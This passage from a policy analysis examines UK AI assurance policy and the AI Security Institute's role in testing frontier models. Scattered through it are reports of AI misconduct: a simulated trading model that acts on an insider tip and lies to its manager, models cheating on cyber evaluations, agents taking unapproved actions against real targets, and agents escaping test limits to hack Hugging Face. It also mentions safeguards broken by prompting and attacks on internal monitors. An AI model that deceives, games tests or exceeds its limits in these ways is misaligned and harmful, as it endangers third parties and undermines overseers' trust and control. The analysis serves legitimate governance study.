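Some of the methods would also work for more severe risks. Advai's attacks could test whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, as well as whether it stays on the subject of refunds. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* adapts a practice from aviation and other safety-critical industries, where a developer makes a specific claim about a system and sets out the argument and evidence for it. The project was about ethical properties, but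 a developer could use the same structure to argue that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons. The developer would still need tests to supply the evidence, and the portfolio contains little advice on such tests.

The other 59 case studies may include one on dangerous capabilities. If three of the 75 covered that subject, a random selection of 16 would miss all three nearly half the time. If ten did, the chance of missing them all would be about 8%. The 16 are also not a random selection, since ten of them come from three companies, Enzai, Holistic AI and Advai. They are reasonable evidence that such case studies are uncommon, but not that there are none.

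Work can also be missing from the portfolio even though firms were doing it. Holistic AI was offering red teaming for language models by September 2024, according to techUK's *AI Adoption Case Study* (2024), but its three entries in the portfolio date from a year earlier and describe other services. A firm with one product to promote may submit four entries, as Enzai did, while a firm with more relevant experience may submit none.

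Contributors' incentives probably also affect which models and risks the case studies cover. Most contributors sell services to companies that use AI, and those companies care about bias, compliance and unreliable chatbots. None of the 16 entries comes from a developer of frontier models. These developers have less reason to advertise their tests in a British directory of assurance techniques, and they might not want to publish details of how they test whether a model will help with weapons.

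The filters are better evidence of what the government had in mind, because DSIT chose them itself. There is no filter for language models or red teaming, although the portfolio had several entries on language models and at least one on red teaming when DSIT updated the search page in April 2026. So even if DSIT picked categories to suit the case studies it already had, it could have included both. Adding them would have taken little effort, and might have encouraged firms that do this work to send in examples.

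## How did frontier models come to be given to the AI Security Institute?

In March 2023 the UK government planned to handle general-purpose models like other AI, through existing regulators supported by assurance. By November it had founded its own institute to test the most capable models. Ministers argued that developers were doing most of the testing, that outsiders could not check the results, and that some tests needed secret knowledge. But they did not give the Institute the right to see models or the power to stop their release. Two successive governments expected the law to eventually bind developers of these models, but in November 2026 the UK still had no legal framework for frontier AI.

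### The white paper of March 2023

DSIT's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. The paper's five principles would not be written into law at first, but DSIT expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to them later.

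Assurance had a supporting role in this plan. Firms would use it to check whether their AI met regulators' requirements, and DSIT thought many would have to buy the service because they could not do all the work in-house.

DSIT recognised that foundation models, its term for general-purpose models, were an awkward fit. Researchers did not agree on how they worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do. A defect in one might quickly affect every product built on it, and large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. Even so, DSIT judged it premature to regulate them specifically. It also thought that innovation would suffer if developers bore too much responsibility just because other firms might use their models in many ways.

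In March 2023, DSIT relied on monitoring and assurance for general-purpose models. Central government teams would monitor how large language models developed. Because a few developers supplied models to many more businesses, DSIT also recognised an "important role" for assurance techniques and technical standards. But it did not explain what an assurance firm should look for in a general-purpose model, or why a developer would give the firm access to it.

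The white paper's one idea aimed at the models themselves is that the government could track the computing power developers used in training, perhaps by requiring them to report models above a certain size. DSIT asked for views on this but did not take it further.

It treated catastrophic risk separately, as the government had in 2021. A new central risk function would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, including existential risk from artificial general intelligence and the use of AI in biological attacks. DSIT did not ask the assurance market to address these risks.

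### From taskforce to institute

The white paper also refers to a Foundation Model Taskforce, which was meant to build British capability and help the country benefit from the technology. The taskforce started with £100 million, was later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and then became the Institute. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the taskforce's work included safety research, finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities.

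Safety soon became the most prominent of these jobs. Viscount Camrose, then a DSIT minister, later acknowledged the change. He told a parliamentary committee, in a transcript published by UK Parliament, that the white paper's tone, though not its substance, had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety.

Ministers gave no single reason for the shift. Donelan called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity". *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), DSIT's response to comments on the white paper, referred to interventions by leading figures in industry and science, and cited a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

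In late October 2023, five days before an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what a frontier developer's safety policy might contain. It describes nine practices. One is to decide in advance how much risk is too much, and to prepare to pause if a model reaches that level before the agreed safeguards are ready. Others include protecting models from theft and giving outsiders a way to report flaws. The government called the list a potential menu and did not require companies to adopt any of it.

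Some of the most specific advice is that developers should let outside evaluators test a model, especially before its release, and give them enough time. Evaluators should also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further) and examine a version without its safety restrictions. Someone who steals or downloads a model may be able to remove those restrictions, so a tester who sees only the protected version cannot tell how much harm the unprotected one could do.

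These evaluators could come from outside government. The UK government described the market for third-party audits as "nascent" and expected it to grow. It thought only tests touching on national security might need a secure setting and people with clearance. The government was therefore still encouraging private firms to assess frontier models days before it founded its own testing body.

At the summit, on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration on sharing responsibility for the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024), several countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. The government also launched the Institute there, and it took over the taskforce's research team. The work on public services and national capability stayed with DSIT.

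DSIT gave several reasons for having a public body do this work. Developers tested their own models, but without a common standard, and nobody outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. Few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems. A public body would be free of commercial pressure. Only governments could run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

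The last reason applies strongly to biological weapons and some cyberattacks. It doesn't explain why a government body should test whether a model manipulates people or gives biased advice, both of which were on the Institute's first list of priorities. The case for government testing of those risks depends on independence and access. An assurance firm could have both if somebody other than the developer paid it and the developer gave it access to the model, but few firms were in that position in 2023.

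The AI Security Institute seems to have ended up with frontier models mainly because it had the money, the security clearances and AI companies' promises of access. DSIT did not announce that these models were off limits to assurance firms, and it promised that the Institute would support and complement the firms "rather than competing". The Institute's early work involved several private evaluators, including the security company Trail of Bits and the research groups METR and Apollo Research, and by February 2024 it had 22 partner organisations.

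### What the Institute tests, and on what terms

DSIT gave the Institute the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Its remit covers highly capable general-purpose models, and also narrow systems with a high potential for harm, such as a specialised model for biology. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute set out four areas of work and gave some early results:

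- Misuse: whether a model makes it easier to cause serious harm, especially with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks. On a set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.
- Societal impacts: how models affect individuals and society. Researchers asked a model for career advice for an invented teenager who liked French and history. It recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when they were less so.
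- Autonomous systems: whether a model can copy itself, deceive people or create more capable models. In a simulation by Apollo Research, a model managing a share portfolio acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time, and frequently lied about it to its manager.
- Safeguards: how well a developer's protections hold up. Basic prompting was enough to break some of them immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

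The Institute presented some of these as demonstrations for the summit and warned that they were not robust evaluations. The trading simulation, for instance, was a single example and does not show how often models would behave this way in real use.

The Institute planned to begin its evaluations with automated question sets, which are broad but shallow, and to use the results to decide what experts should examine more closely. Other studies would compare what people can do using a model with what they can do using existing tools such as a search engine. This comparison matters for biological weapons because a model that repeats what is already on the web adds little danger.

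The Institute tests models before and after release. In early 2024 it had about two dozen researchers and could not test every model, so it chose those most likely to have harmful capabilities. It judged this partly by the computing power used to train them and partly by how accessible they would be.

The Institute relied on developers agreeing to give it access to their models. The leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, and in the founding paper DSIT wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the Institute. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that in May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the Institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, according to a statement carried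 by Wired-Gov.

According to its founding paper, the Institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", and its evaluations do not aim to designate any system as "safe". DSIT explained in 2024 that it was unclear whether existing techniques could justify such a verdict. The Institute is not responsible for decisions to release a model. If it found a potentially dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the rest of government, but it could not order the developer to do anything.

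The AI Safety Institute described its role as "a secondary check" that supplements developers' own tests. It gives developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy".

### Why a customer cannot rely on the Institute's tests

Suppose a bank is considering using a model in its customer service and hears that the Institute has tested it. An auditor would reach a conclusion for users like the bank, but the Institute works mainly for the government, which wants early warning of dangers so that it can decide how to respond. The bank might never see the findings, because the Institute planned to publish only a selection and withhold anything commercially sensitive or relevant to national security.

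Published findings would not settle the bank's question either. The Institute sets no pass mark, so the bank would have to decide for itself what counts as good enough. It also could not properly judge the evidence, because the Institute keeps the details of its methods secret. The Institute does this to stop anyone from manipulating the results, for example by training a model to do well on the test questions. That is sensible, but if an auditor did the same, its clients would have little to rely on except its reputation.

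The bank also has nobody to hold to account if the findings are wrong. Most of the tests cover other matters, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and the bank can learn little from them about whether the model will quote the wrong interest rate.

The same terms suit the government quite well. Ministers are used to acting on uncertain warnings, and the Institute can tell them that a new model is much better at hacking than the last one without deciding what level of ability is unacceptable. An assurance firm that has to reach a conclusion must decide that. If the Institute had to certify models, it would need agreed criteria, which did not exist in 2023, and it might be pressured to approve a popular product.

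### The case for binding rules

By February 2024 DSIT was less confident that regulating by use would be enough. It still considered this the right approach for the large majority of AI systems, but wrote that highly capable general-purpose systems had "the least coverage by existing regulation while presenting some of the greatest potential risk".

DSIT illustrated the problem with an invented accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool. The tool discriminates because its maker built it on a foreign foundation model trained on biased data. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable, and in limited circumstances the toolmaker. The model's developer, who was best placed to prevent the fault, would probably not be liable. A year earlier DSIT had worried about giving developers too much responsibility, but it now concluded that organisations deploying these systems might not be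 able to identify or reduce the risks, and that new duties on developers could work better.

DSIT expected every country to want some mandatory rules eventually. In the UK these would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The government could identify those models by combining the computing power used in training with tests of capability in risky areas, and adjust the thresholds as AI improved. Developers might have to disclose information about training data, manage risks and take steps against misuse. DSIT also admitted that companies might not keep voluntary promises, because they were competing intensely to release better models and their commercial incentives might not match the public good.

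But it set demanding conditions for legislating. Ministers would first have to conclude that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that developers could not be trusted to carry out voluntary measures effectively, and that existing legal powers were insufficient. They would also have to be confident that a law would significantly reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation or competition. This caution was arguably reasonable, because a law written around the models of 2024 could have dated quickly. However, much of the evidence for acting would have to come from the companies' voluntary cooperation, which was itself in doubt.

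After replacing the Conservatives in government in July 2024, Labour used that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, to promise to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, media reports suggested that the bill would make the companies' existing safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers do not run day to day. By November 2026, the commitments were still voluntary, and the AI Security Institute had moved to another government department but had not become an arm's-length body.

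### From "safety" to "security"

Ten days after the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a minister told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on, which was serious risks with security implications. In the statement, republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2025), the minister gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples, and said the Institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

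The minister added that the department dealt with those subjects elsewhere, citing its AI assurance programme and a competition to develop ways of tackling bias. This is one of the clearest official statements of how the government divided the work. The Institute would handle security, and assurance would help the wider economy adopt AI safely and responsibly.

"Always" was an exaggeration, since the founding paper lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of early evaluations, and the study of career advice was about these problems. The name change therefore confirmed that bias was no longer a priority, at least in the models that the Institute tests. The assurance market could only partly take over this work, because firms that audit products may have no access to the underlying models.

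Crime became more prominent in the Institute's work. The Institute has since published a method for measuring how models could assist in fraud and cybercrime, and in December 2025 it described its work with the rest of government on AI-generated images of child abuse.

Otherwise, AISI's work changed less than its new name might suggest. Its publications list shows that it continued to study how chatbots influence voters, how persuasive they are and whether they flatter their users. It also kept working on loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively restrain an AI system. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, as part of a £27 million programme.

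### What the Institute does now

The Institute still tests models for individual developers and has also begun to report on frontier AI as a whole. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. The tests continue to depend on agreements with companies. In September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and later announced an expanded partnership with Google DeepMind and a new one with Microsoft.

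In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. The length of the cyber tasks that models can finish on their own has been doubling every few months, and the doubling time has shortened.

In July 2026 the Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it gets the desired result in a way the testers did not intend, for instance by finding the answer instead of working it out. A tester who looked only at the score would credit the model with a skill it had not shown. The Institute also found that models did better when it raised the usual limit on the computing power they could use during a test, so a low limit makes them look less capable than they are.

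Both findings matter to anyone who hopes to turn such tests into a standard assurance service. The score depends on conditions the tester chooses, and someone has to read through what the model did to know what the score means. The Institute has released software to help with this, which private firms can also use.

AISI does not need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but nobody can recall them once they are published. In 2026 AISI found that two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber skills as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An agreement to test a closed model before release may therefore give AISI only about half a year before a similar ability is freely available.

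The Institute has also started to examine how developers supervise their own AI. One of its teams attacks frontier companies' internal monitoring systems to look for weaknesses. This is closer to auditing a company's procedures than to measuring what a model can do. Assurance firms have more experience of auditing procedures, though rarely with monitoring systems like these.

The testing itself has become hazardous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without the Institute's approval. AISI published a report on the incident, and in October it examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that others rely on). AISI tightened the security of its tests and said that more work remained. In separate simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unapproved activity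 of this kind more often than the company's earlier models. An assurance firm running similar tests would need very good containment, which is another reason to leave some of them to a well-funded public body.

### What became of the promised law

Two years after the King's Speech, Parliament had still not received the bill. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer again urged ministers to put AI principles into statute (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

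Pressure grew the following month, when several of OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the incident in a letter of 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), was noncommittal in a letter to the chair of another committee on 23 September, saying that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

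On 8 October, Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that ministers had struggled to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later the government announced some measures, but no frontier AI bill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would consider adding protections to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They were looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and at the risk of autonomous systems evading human oversight.

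In mid-October the government went further than this announcement suggested. It tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Smith, who opposed how ministers had introduced the clause, explained that the bill could cover a model and its developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used the model.

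This would be a significant change, because the government could demand what the Institute has had to request. But the state's power over a model would depend on who was using it, much as in the 2023 white paper, so that power might not cover a dangerous model that no essential service had adopted.

Smith also argued that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose early access to them if it asked too much of their developers. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no law on frontier AI when companies made those decisions, so the figures can't show how such a law would affect releases. They suggest that developers are willing to keep products out of a market of Britain's size.

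It is unclear whether the clause has become law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, was agreed on 10 November, after the clause had appeared, and published on 18 November. It still lists the lack of statutory powers for access to models among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, along with the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

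The committee called the Institute's work invaluable but wanted the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute will see a new model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the Institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

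## What do the two 2024 documents say about frontier models?

DSIT briefly discusses frontier models in both of its 2024 assurance documents, whereas CDEI did not discuss them in 2021. DSIT accepts that testing these models is a form of assurance, but it leaves most of the work to their developers and the AI Safety Institute. It doesn't explain what an assurance firm should check in a frontier model or how the firm could get access to one. DSIT mentions existential risk in half a sentence in the February document and not at all in the November one.

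### The *Introduction* of February 2024

The *Introduction to AI assurance* discusses general-purpose models in a box of about 120 words. When DSIT published it, ChatGPT had been available for more than a year and the Institute was three months old. That month DSIT also conceded that existing regulation covered general-purpose models poorly. Leaving these models out of the guide would have been much harder to defend than it was in 2021.

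In the box, DSIT states that assurance is "also relevant" to frontier models. It cites the Bletchley Declaration, in which it says governments recommended that firms adopt assurance measures, including safety testing and evaluations to measure, monitor and mitigate the potentially harmful capabilities of these models. DSIT adds that the Institute was building the means to identify risks from advanced AI and would expand the UK's assurance ecosystem by offering new tools.

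DSIT treats looking for dangerous capabilities as a kind of assurance, which CDEI never suggested in 2021. But the firms in question are frontier model developers, and DSIT gives independent assurance firms no part in the testing. It expects them to benefit later, when the Institute's tools reach the market. The Institute has since released testing software that private firms can use, as DSIT expected, but the software doesn't give a firm access to a closed model or a client who will pay for the test.

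The guide's only reference to catastrophic risk comes earlier, where DSIT explains why assurance matters. DSIT acknowledges a "notable debate" about existential risks to humanity, then turns in the same sentence to "more immediate" concerns about bias, loss of privacy and job losses. This was sensible for most of the guide's readers, since a company that buys software to sift CVs can't address existential risks. But the contrast leaves out risks that are both severe and immediate, such as a model helping a criminal break into a hospital's network. The Institute was already testing models for abilities of this kind.

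DSIT explains six assurance techniques, each with an invented example. Two of the examples are the recruitment tool and the mortgage model described earlier. The others concern an education website that recommends videos, a company that sorts waste with AI, a manufacturer that wants to sell abroad, and a technology company that seeks certificates for its products. None of them involves a general-purpose model, though DSIT doesn't describe the technology company's products, which could include a chatbot. The certifier would have to check a chatbot against a product standard, and standards for AI systems were still under development.

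In the recruitment and mortgage examples, the outside expert can examine the system closely because the client controls it. These examples don't help a company that has built a tutoring app on GPT-4, which needs to know what to ask the model's developer and which faults it can correct itself. Many of the guide's readers were probably in this position by early 2024, and an example about them would have been more useful than the one about waste.

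DSIT gives GPT-4 as an example of what assurance techniques cover, so general-purpose models are within scope, but its aims for checking a model are more limited. The model should work as intended, be accurate and avoid harms such as unwanted bias. To check this, DSIT suggests impact assessments, bias audits and performance testing. Red teaming isn't one of the guide's techniques. The closest is risk assessment, which DSIT defines to include the use of a technology for misinformation "or other malicious purposes". An assurance firm could stretch this to cover help with a cyberattack, but DSIT's accompanying example is about recommending videos.

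The guide is most thorough on bias. DSIT lists published standards for four questions in a bias audit: what bias means, how an organisation should manage it, how to measure it and how much of it is acceptable. The same questions arise in testing whether a model can help with a weapon, but DSIT lists no standards for that test, and the guide says that a check without standards is only advice. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, the research competition the guide promotes, was also about bias.

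DSIT gives readers little help in following up the box. It describes the roles in assurance of regulators, accreditation bodies, government, standards bodies, researchers, civil society and professional bodies. Under government, it describes its own assurance programme but does not mention the Institute, and the further resources at the end do not list it either.

### The evidence behind the November study

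*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* draws on research that three contractors finished between March and June 2024, before the general election in July. Labour ministers therefore published a study based on evidence their predecessors had commissioned.

On 21 November 2023, less than three weeks after it launched the Institute, the government awarded the consultancy Frontier Economics a £159,725 contract for work under the assurance programme, according to its register of public contracts (Contracts Finder, 2023). This is probably the contract for the economic analysis, which Imperial College London dates to May 2024. In the contract notice, the government explains that assurance firms should help organisations show that their AI is effective, reliable and ethical, but doesn't mention frontier AI.

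Frontier Economics estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK. Together they employed about 12,600 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, a measure of what firms contribute to the economy. If the market kept growing as it had over the previous five years, it could reach £6.53 billion by 2035.

Of the 524 suppliers, 225 (43%) were AI developers, the largest group. Another 182 were diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other services. A further 84 specialised in assurance, and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and assured it in-house. An earlier government study had found only 17 specialists. DSIT took the rise to 84 as a sign of rapid growth, although some of it may reflect differences in how the two studies searched for such firms.

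The figure for developers covers firms that develop AI of any kind, and DSIT doesn't say how many of them make general-purpose models. The figure shows that AI developers supply much of the assurance on sale in the UK, but it can't show how much of the testing of frontier models is done by the companies that developed them, or how many of the other 299 firms could test one.

Market estimates are also limited because they count only what customers buy or might buy. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, a short summary of the analysis, lists "positive externalities", or benefits to people outside a transaction, as one of four barriers to growth. When a company pays for assurance, some of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, so companies buy less than would be best for society. Tests for dangerous capabilities are an extreme case of this,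 so demand for them could be close to nil even in a market worth £6.53 billion.

The other three barriers are that buyers and sellers have unequal information, that the future of the AI market is uncertain, and that firms fail to coordinate. Frontier Economics proposed five kinds of policy in response: awareness raising, incentives to buy assurance, accreditation, support for research and development, and consortiums of assurance firms. The summary doesn't mention frontier models, but it is short and could easily omit something the full analysis covers.

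Houghton and King (2024) wanted to know which terms people in business understand. In *AI Assurance Taxonomies*, they reported a survey of 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries. Almost all respondents were familiar with risk assessment (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%) and conformity assessments (61%). The least familiar techniques were model cards (37%) and red teaming (35%).

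Of these, model cards and red teaming matter most for frontier models. A model card is a developer's description of a model's purpose, test results and shortcomings. For a company that rents a model, the card may be the main source of information about those tests. If nearly two-thirds of business leaders don't know that model cards exist, few companies are likely to ask for one or notice if it omits something important. Red teaming is less of a concern for the typical customer, who would not usually commission it for a frontier model.

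The high percentages deserve some scepticism because, as Houghton and King point out, respondents recognised terms from established business practice. A manager who knows about risk assessment from running a factory may not know how to assess the risks of a language model. Only 44% of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with UK rules, which is probably a better guide to how well they understood the subject.

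Houghton and King also interviewed 30 business leaders in recruitment, financial services and the self-driving vehicle industry. Leaders in the vehicle industry were mainly concerned with physical safety, and those in the other two sectors with fairness and bias. CDEI had focused on the same three sectors in its industry survey after the 2021 roadmap. All three use AI for fairly well-defined tasks, so choosing them made it unlikely that anyone would raise the problems of a model with no set task.

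In July 2024 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which several UK regulators work together, reported similar views in a review of assurance providers. Some providers thought standards for particular uses would matter more than broad AI frameworks, because each use has its own risks. Such standards suit recruitment tools and medical software better than the general-purpose models they are built on.

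### What the public thought, and what counts as assurance

The third contractor, Thinks Insight & Strategy, held two rounds of focus groups with 35 people. Participants discussed four uses of AI: driverless cars, personalised healthcare, lesson planning and unlocking a phone with one's face. None of these is a general-purpose model, although a handful of participants mentioned using tools such as ChatGPT.

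*Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (Thinks Insight & Strategy, 2024) found that participants cared as much about who checked AI products as about how they were checked. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise, and thought that developers were in no position to judge their own products because they stood to profit. Certificates reassured them about most of the four products discussed, but even thorough testing did not persuade many of them about driverless cars, which they considered the riskiest. A sample of 35 people can't show how common these views are in the UK. But if thorough testing doesn't reassure people about a driverless car, a developer's certificate is unlikely to reassure them about a model that might help someone make a weapon.

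Participants worried about AI causing job losses and about "bad actors" using it to spread misinformation on a mass scale. Thinks Insight & Strategy commented that AI assurance covers bias but not these broader effects on society. If that is right, much of the Institute's testing is not assurance, because it is meant to find ways bad actors could misuse a model.

This is hard to reconcile with what DSIT wrote. In February, DSIT defined risk assessment, an assurance technique, to include malicious uses and gave misinformation as the example. In November, it named bias, privacy and job losses as risks of AI, and presented assurance as a way to measure and evaluate AI's risks. The main study and one of its annexes therefore conflict on whether job losses are a matter for assurance, and DSIT published them together without comment. The researchers were writing about public attitudes, and may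 have meant only that a check on one product can't prevent mass unemployment. Still, an assurance firm would have found support both for and against the view that the government wanted it to look for misuse.

### The argument about access to models

DSIT's most useful argument about frontier models is in a passage on the supply of assurance that doesn't name them. DSIT argues that a supplier needs to know how a developer made a model to build a tool that checks it properly. Developers know this about their own models, which may help to explain why they are the largest group of suppliers. But they may lack legal, ethical or sociological expertise, and may accept risks that the people using the model would not. The focus groups also showed that the public distrusts checks by a developer with a commercial interest in the result. DSIT therefore wants independent firms to do more, but concludes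 that they won't be able to produce suitable tools without access to models and developers' cooperation.

The argument is strongest for closed general-purpose models, because a company that pays to use GPT-4 can't let its auditor examine the model. Only OpenAI can give that access, and it has no contract with the auditor.

DSIT slightly overstates the point. Outsiders can learn a good deal from a model's answers alone, as Resaro did in Singapore, and they can examine open-weight models without permission. Restricted access matters more when an auditor wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because safeguards can hide what the model could do without them.

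Having identified this obstacle, DSIT did little about it. The study announces four actions:

- an online platform that brings together guidance and tools for assurance
- a roadmap for third-party assurance
- joint work with the Institute
- a tool that explains the terms used in different countries

None of the measures in these documents would require a developer to give an auditor access. In the roadmap, DSIT says it would "explore all possible avenues" to a trusted market, but the only one it discusses in any detail is making assurance a profession like accountancy, and a highly qualified auditor would still need permission from a developer such as OpenAI.

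### What DSIT planned for powerful models

The November study does not use the terms "general-purpose model", "foundation model" or "frontier model", but DSIT discusses powerful models in several places under other names.

In a passage on regulation, DSIT repeats the King's Speech promise of binding requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI systems. These would build on the voluntary commitments companies made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and would strengthen the Institute. Everyone else would remain under the existing regulators. DSIT doesn't say whether assurance firms could check compliance with the new requirements, though this would have been an obvious source of work for the assurance market.

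Some people in the industry expected the law to affect them even if it covered very few models. In *Where are we now with AI assurance*, published in March 2025 by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, an interviewee predicted a UK law towards the end of that year. He thought it would focus on frontier models, build on the Institute's work and set the general direction for later rules affecting assurance. Without the bill, assurance firms have not had that direction.

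The clearest commitment on frontier models is the third of the four actions. DSIT argues that people need new techniques for evaluating and assuring AI because its capabilities keep advancing. RTA and the Institute would work together to research and develop these techniques and get them adopted. This could have closed much of the gap between the two programmes, because the Institute knew how to test frontier models and RTA knew the firms that might turn those tests into a service. But DSIT named no project, deadline or sum of money for the collaboration, and did not say which of the Institute's methods the market could use.

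DSIT also promised more money for the Institute's Systemic Safety grants and for work to stimulate the assurance ecosystem. "Systemic" safety concerns the institutions and infrastructure in which people use AI, so these grants were not mainly for testing models. DSIT said it would look at other ways to grow the "domestic AI safety market", perhaps through capital investment or further grants, and give a public update by spring 2025. The term "AI safety market" suggests that officials could imagine companies selling safety as well as assurance, though DSIT doesn't explain the difference.

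*Assuring growth*, a July 2024 paper from the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, sets out a more specific plan for supporting technologies that assure AI. Examples include monitoring built into computer hardware, tools that examine a model's inner workings, and ways of giving outsiders controlled access to parts of a model, such as its weights (the numbers it has learned in training). The Foundation wanted the government to put £10 million of the Institute's existing budget into seed funding for the most important of these technologies, and to give the companies developing them free computing power. It also proposed another £50 million for prizes and other payments for results, and a three-year plan for introducing mandatory assurance standards.

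This plan would have addressed two of the obstacles DSIT described by funding tools that customers were not demanding and helping outsiders examine models. But spending £10 million on start-ups would have left the Institute with that much less for its own tests. DSIT's promise of extra money avoided this trade-off but was much vaguer.

The last of these passages is a box on the external assurance of "public-facing" models, which for DSIT include publicly accessible large language models and services such as social media. DSIT calls outside scrutiny of them "critical". It wants policymakers, civil society and users to be able to influence how companies train and deploy these models, and thinks independent assurance has an important role in holding the companies to account. It also wants researchers to have data to help them understand models' "capabilities and controllability". This is the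 closest DSIT comes in the study to asking independent firms to examine general-purpose models.

DSIT proposes using privacy-enhancing technologies. Some let an outsider run an agreed calculation on a company's data and see only the result, so the company doesn't have to hand over the data. One of DSIT's examples is the Institute's partnership with OpenMined, an organisation that develops such technology. This approach suits developers that would welcome an audit but worry about their secrets, though it does nothing about developers that would prefer not to be audited.

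### The draft of AI Management Essentials

On the day it published the study, DSIT opened a consultation on *AI Management Essentials* (2024), a questionnaire that organisations could use to assess how they manage AI. The questionnaire was for organisations of any size that develop or use AI, but mainly for small ones. Its ten sections, on subjects such as fairness, risk assessment and data protection, assess an organisation's procedures but not its products.

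The draft questionnaire never mentions general-purpose models or the Institute. In it, DSIT does refer companies that develop "the most advanced AI systems" to a scheme the OECD was then preparing for the G7, under which companies report on how they manage the risks of advanced AI. In November, then, DSIT's study said the Institute and a future law would deal with the most advanced developers, while its questionnaire referred them to the OECD scheme. The two answers are compatible, but DSIT did not explain how they would fit together.

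One question asks whether the organisation has defined the conditions under which it would have to stop developing or using an AI system, which resembles the advice the government gave frontier developers in 2023. This question is very important for a frontier developer, but DSIT gives no example of such a condition. Because organisations assess themselves, a developer could tick "yes, for all" after setting a threshold that no model would ever reach.

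Other questions are meant for organisations that buy AI from someone else, and they work badly for general-purpose models. DSIT asks whether the organisation has records of the full extent of the data used to train a bought-in system. A small firm using GPT-4 would have to answer "not for any", because OpenAI doesn't publish that information. The firm would then skip the next question, about whether it has done due diligence on the training data to guard against bias. Yet DSIT explains that due diligence can mean asking the developer for the results of its own bias audits, which a firm could do without any records of the data. The firms that know least about their model would therefore miss the question that might have prompted them to ask for those results.

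DSIT's consultation on the AI Management Essentials tool received 65 responses. According to the government's reply, *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, respondents pointed out that organisations using pre-trained models often can't see the supplier's internal processes or training data, and suggested a separate set of questions for them. Most respondents liked the questionnaire, and an overwhelming majority agreed that requiring government suppliers to complete it would encourage good practice.

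DSIT decided not to publish a final version. In its reply, last updated on 6 February 2026, DSIT accepts that the scope was too broad and plans to aim any future guidance at small and medium-sized firms that deploy AI. This makes sense for those firms, which had found some of the questions too technical. But the new guidance would not cover the companies that develop AI, so the question about when to stop development would probably disappear.

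### Sorting the passages

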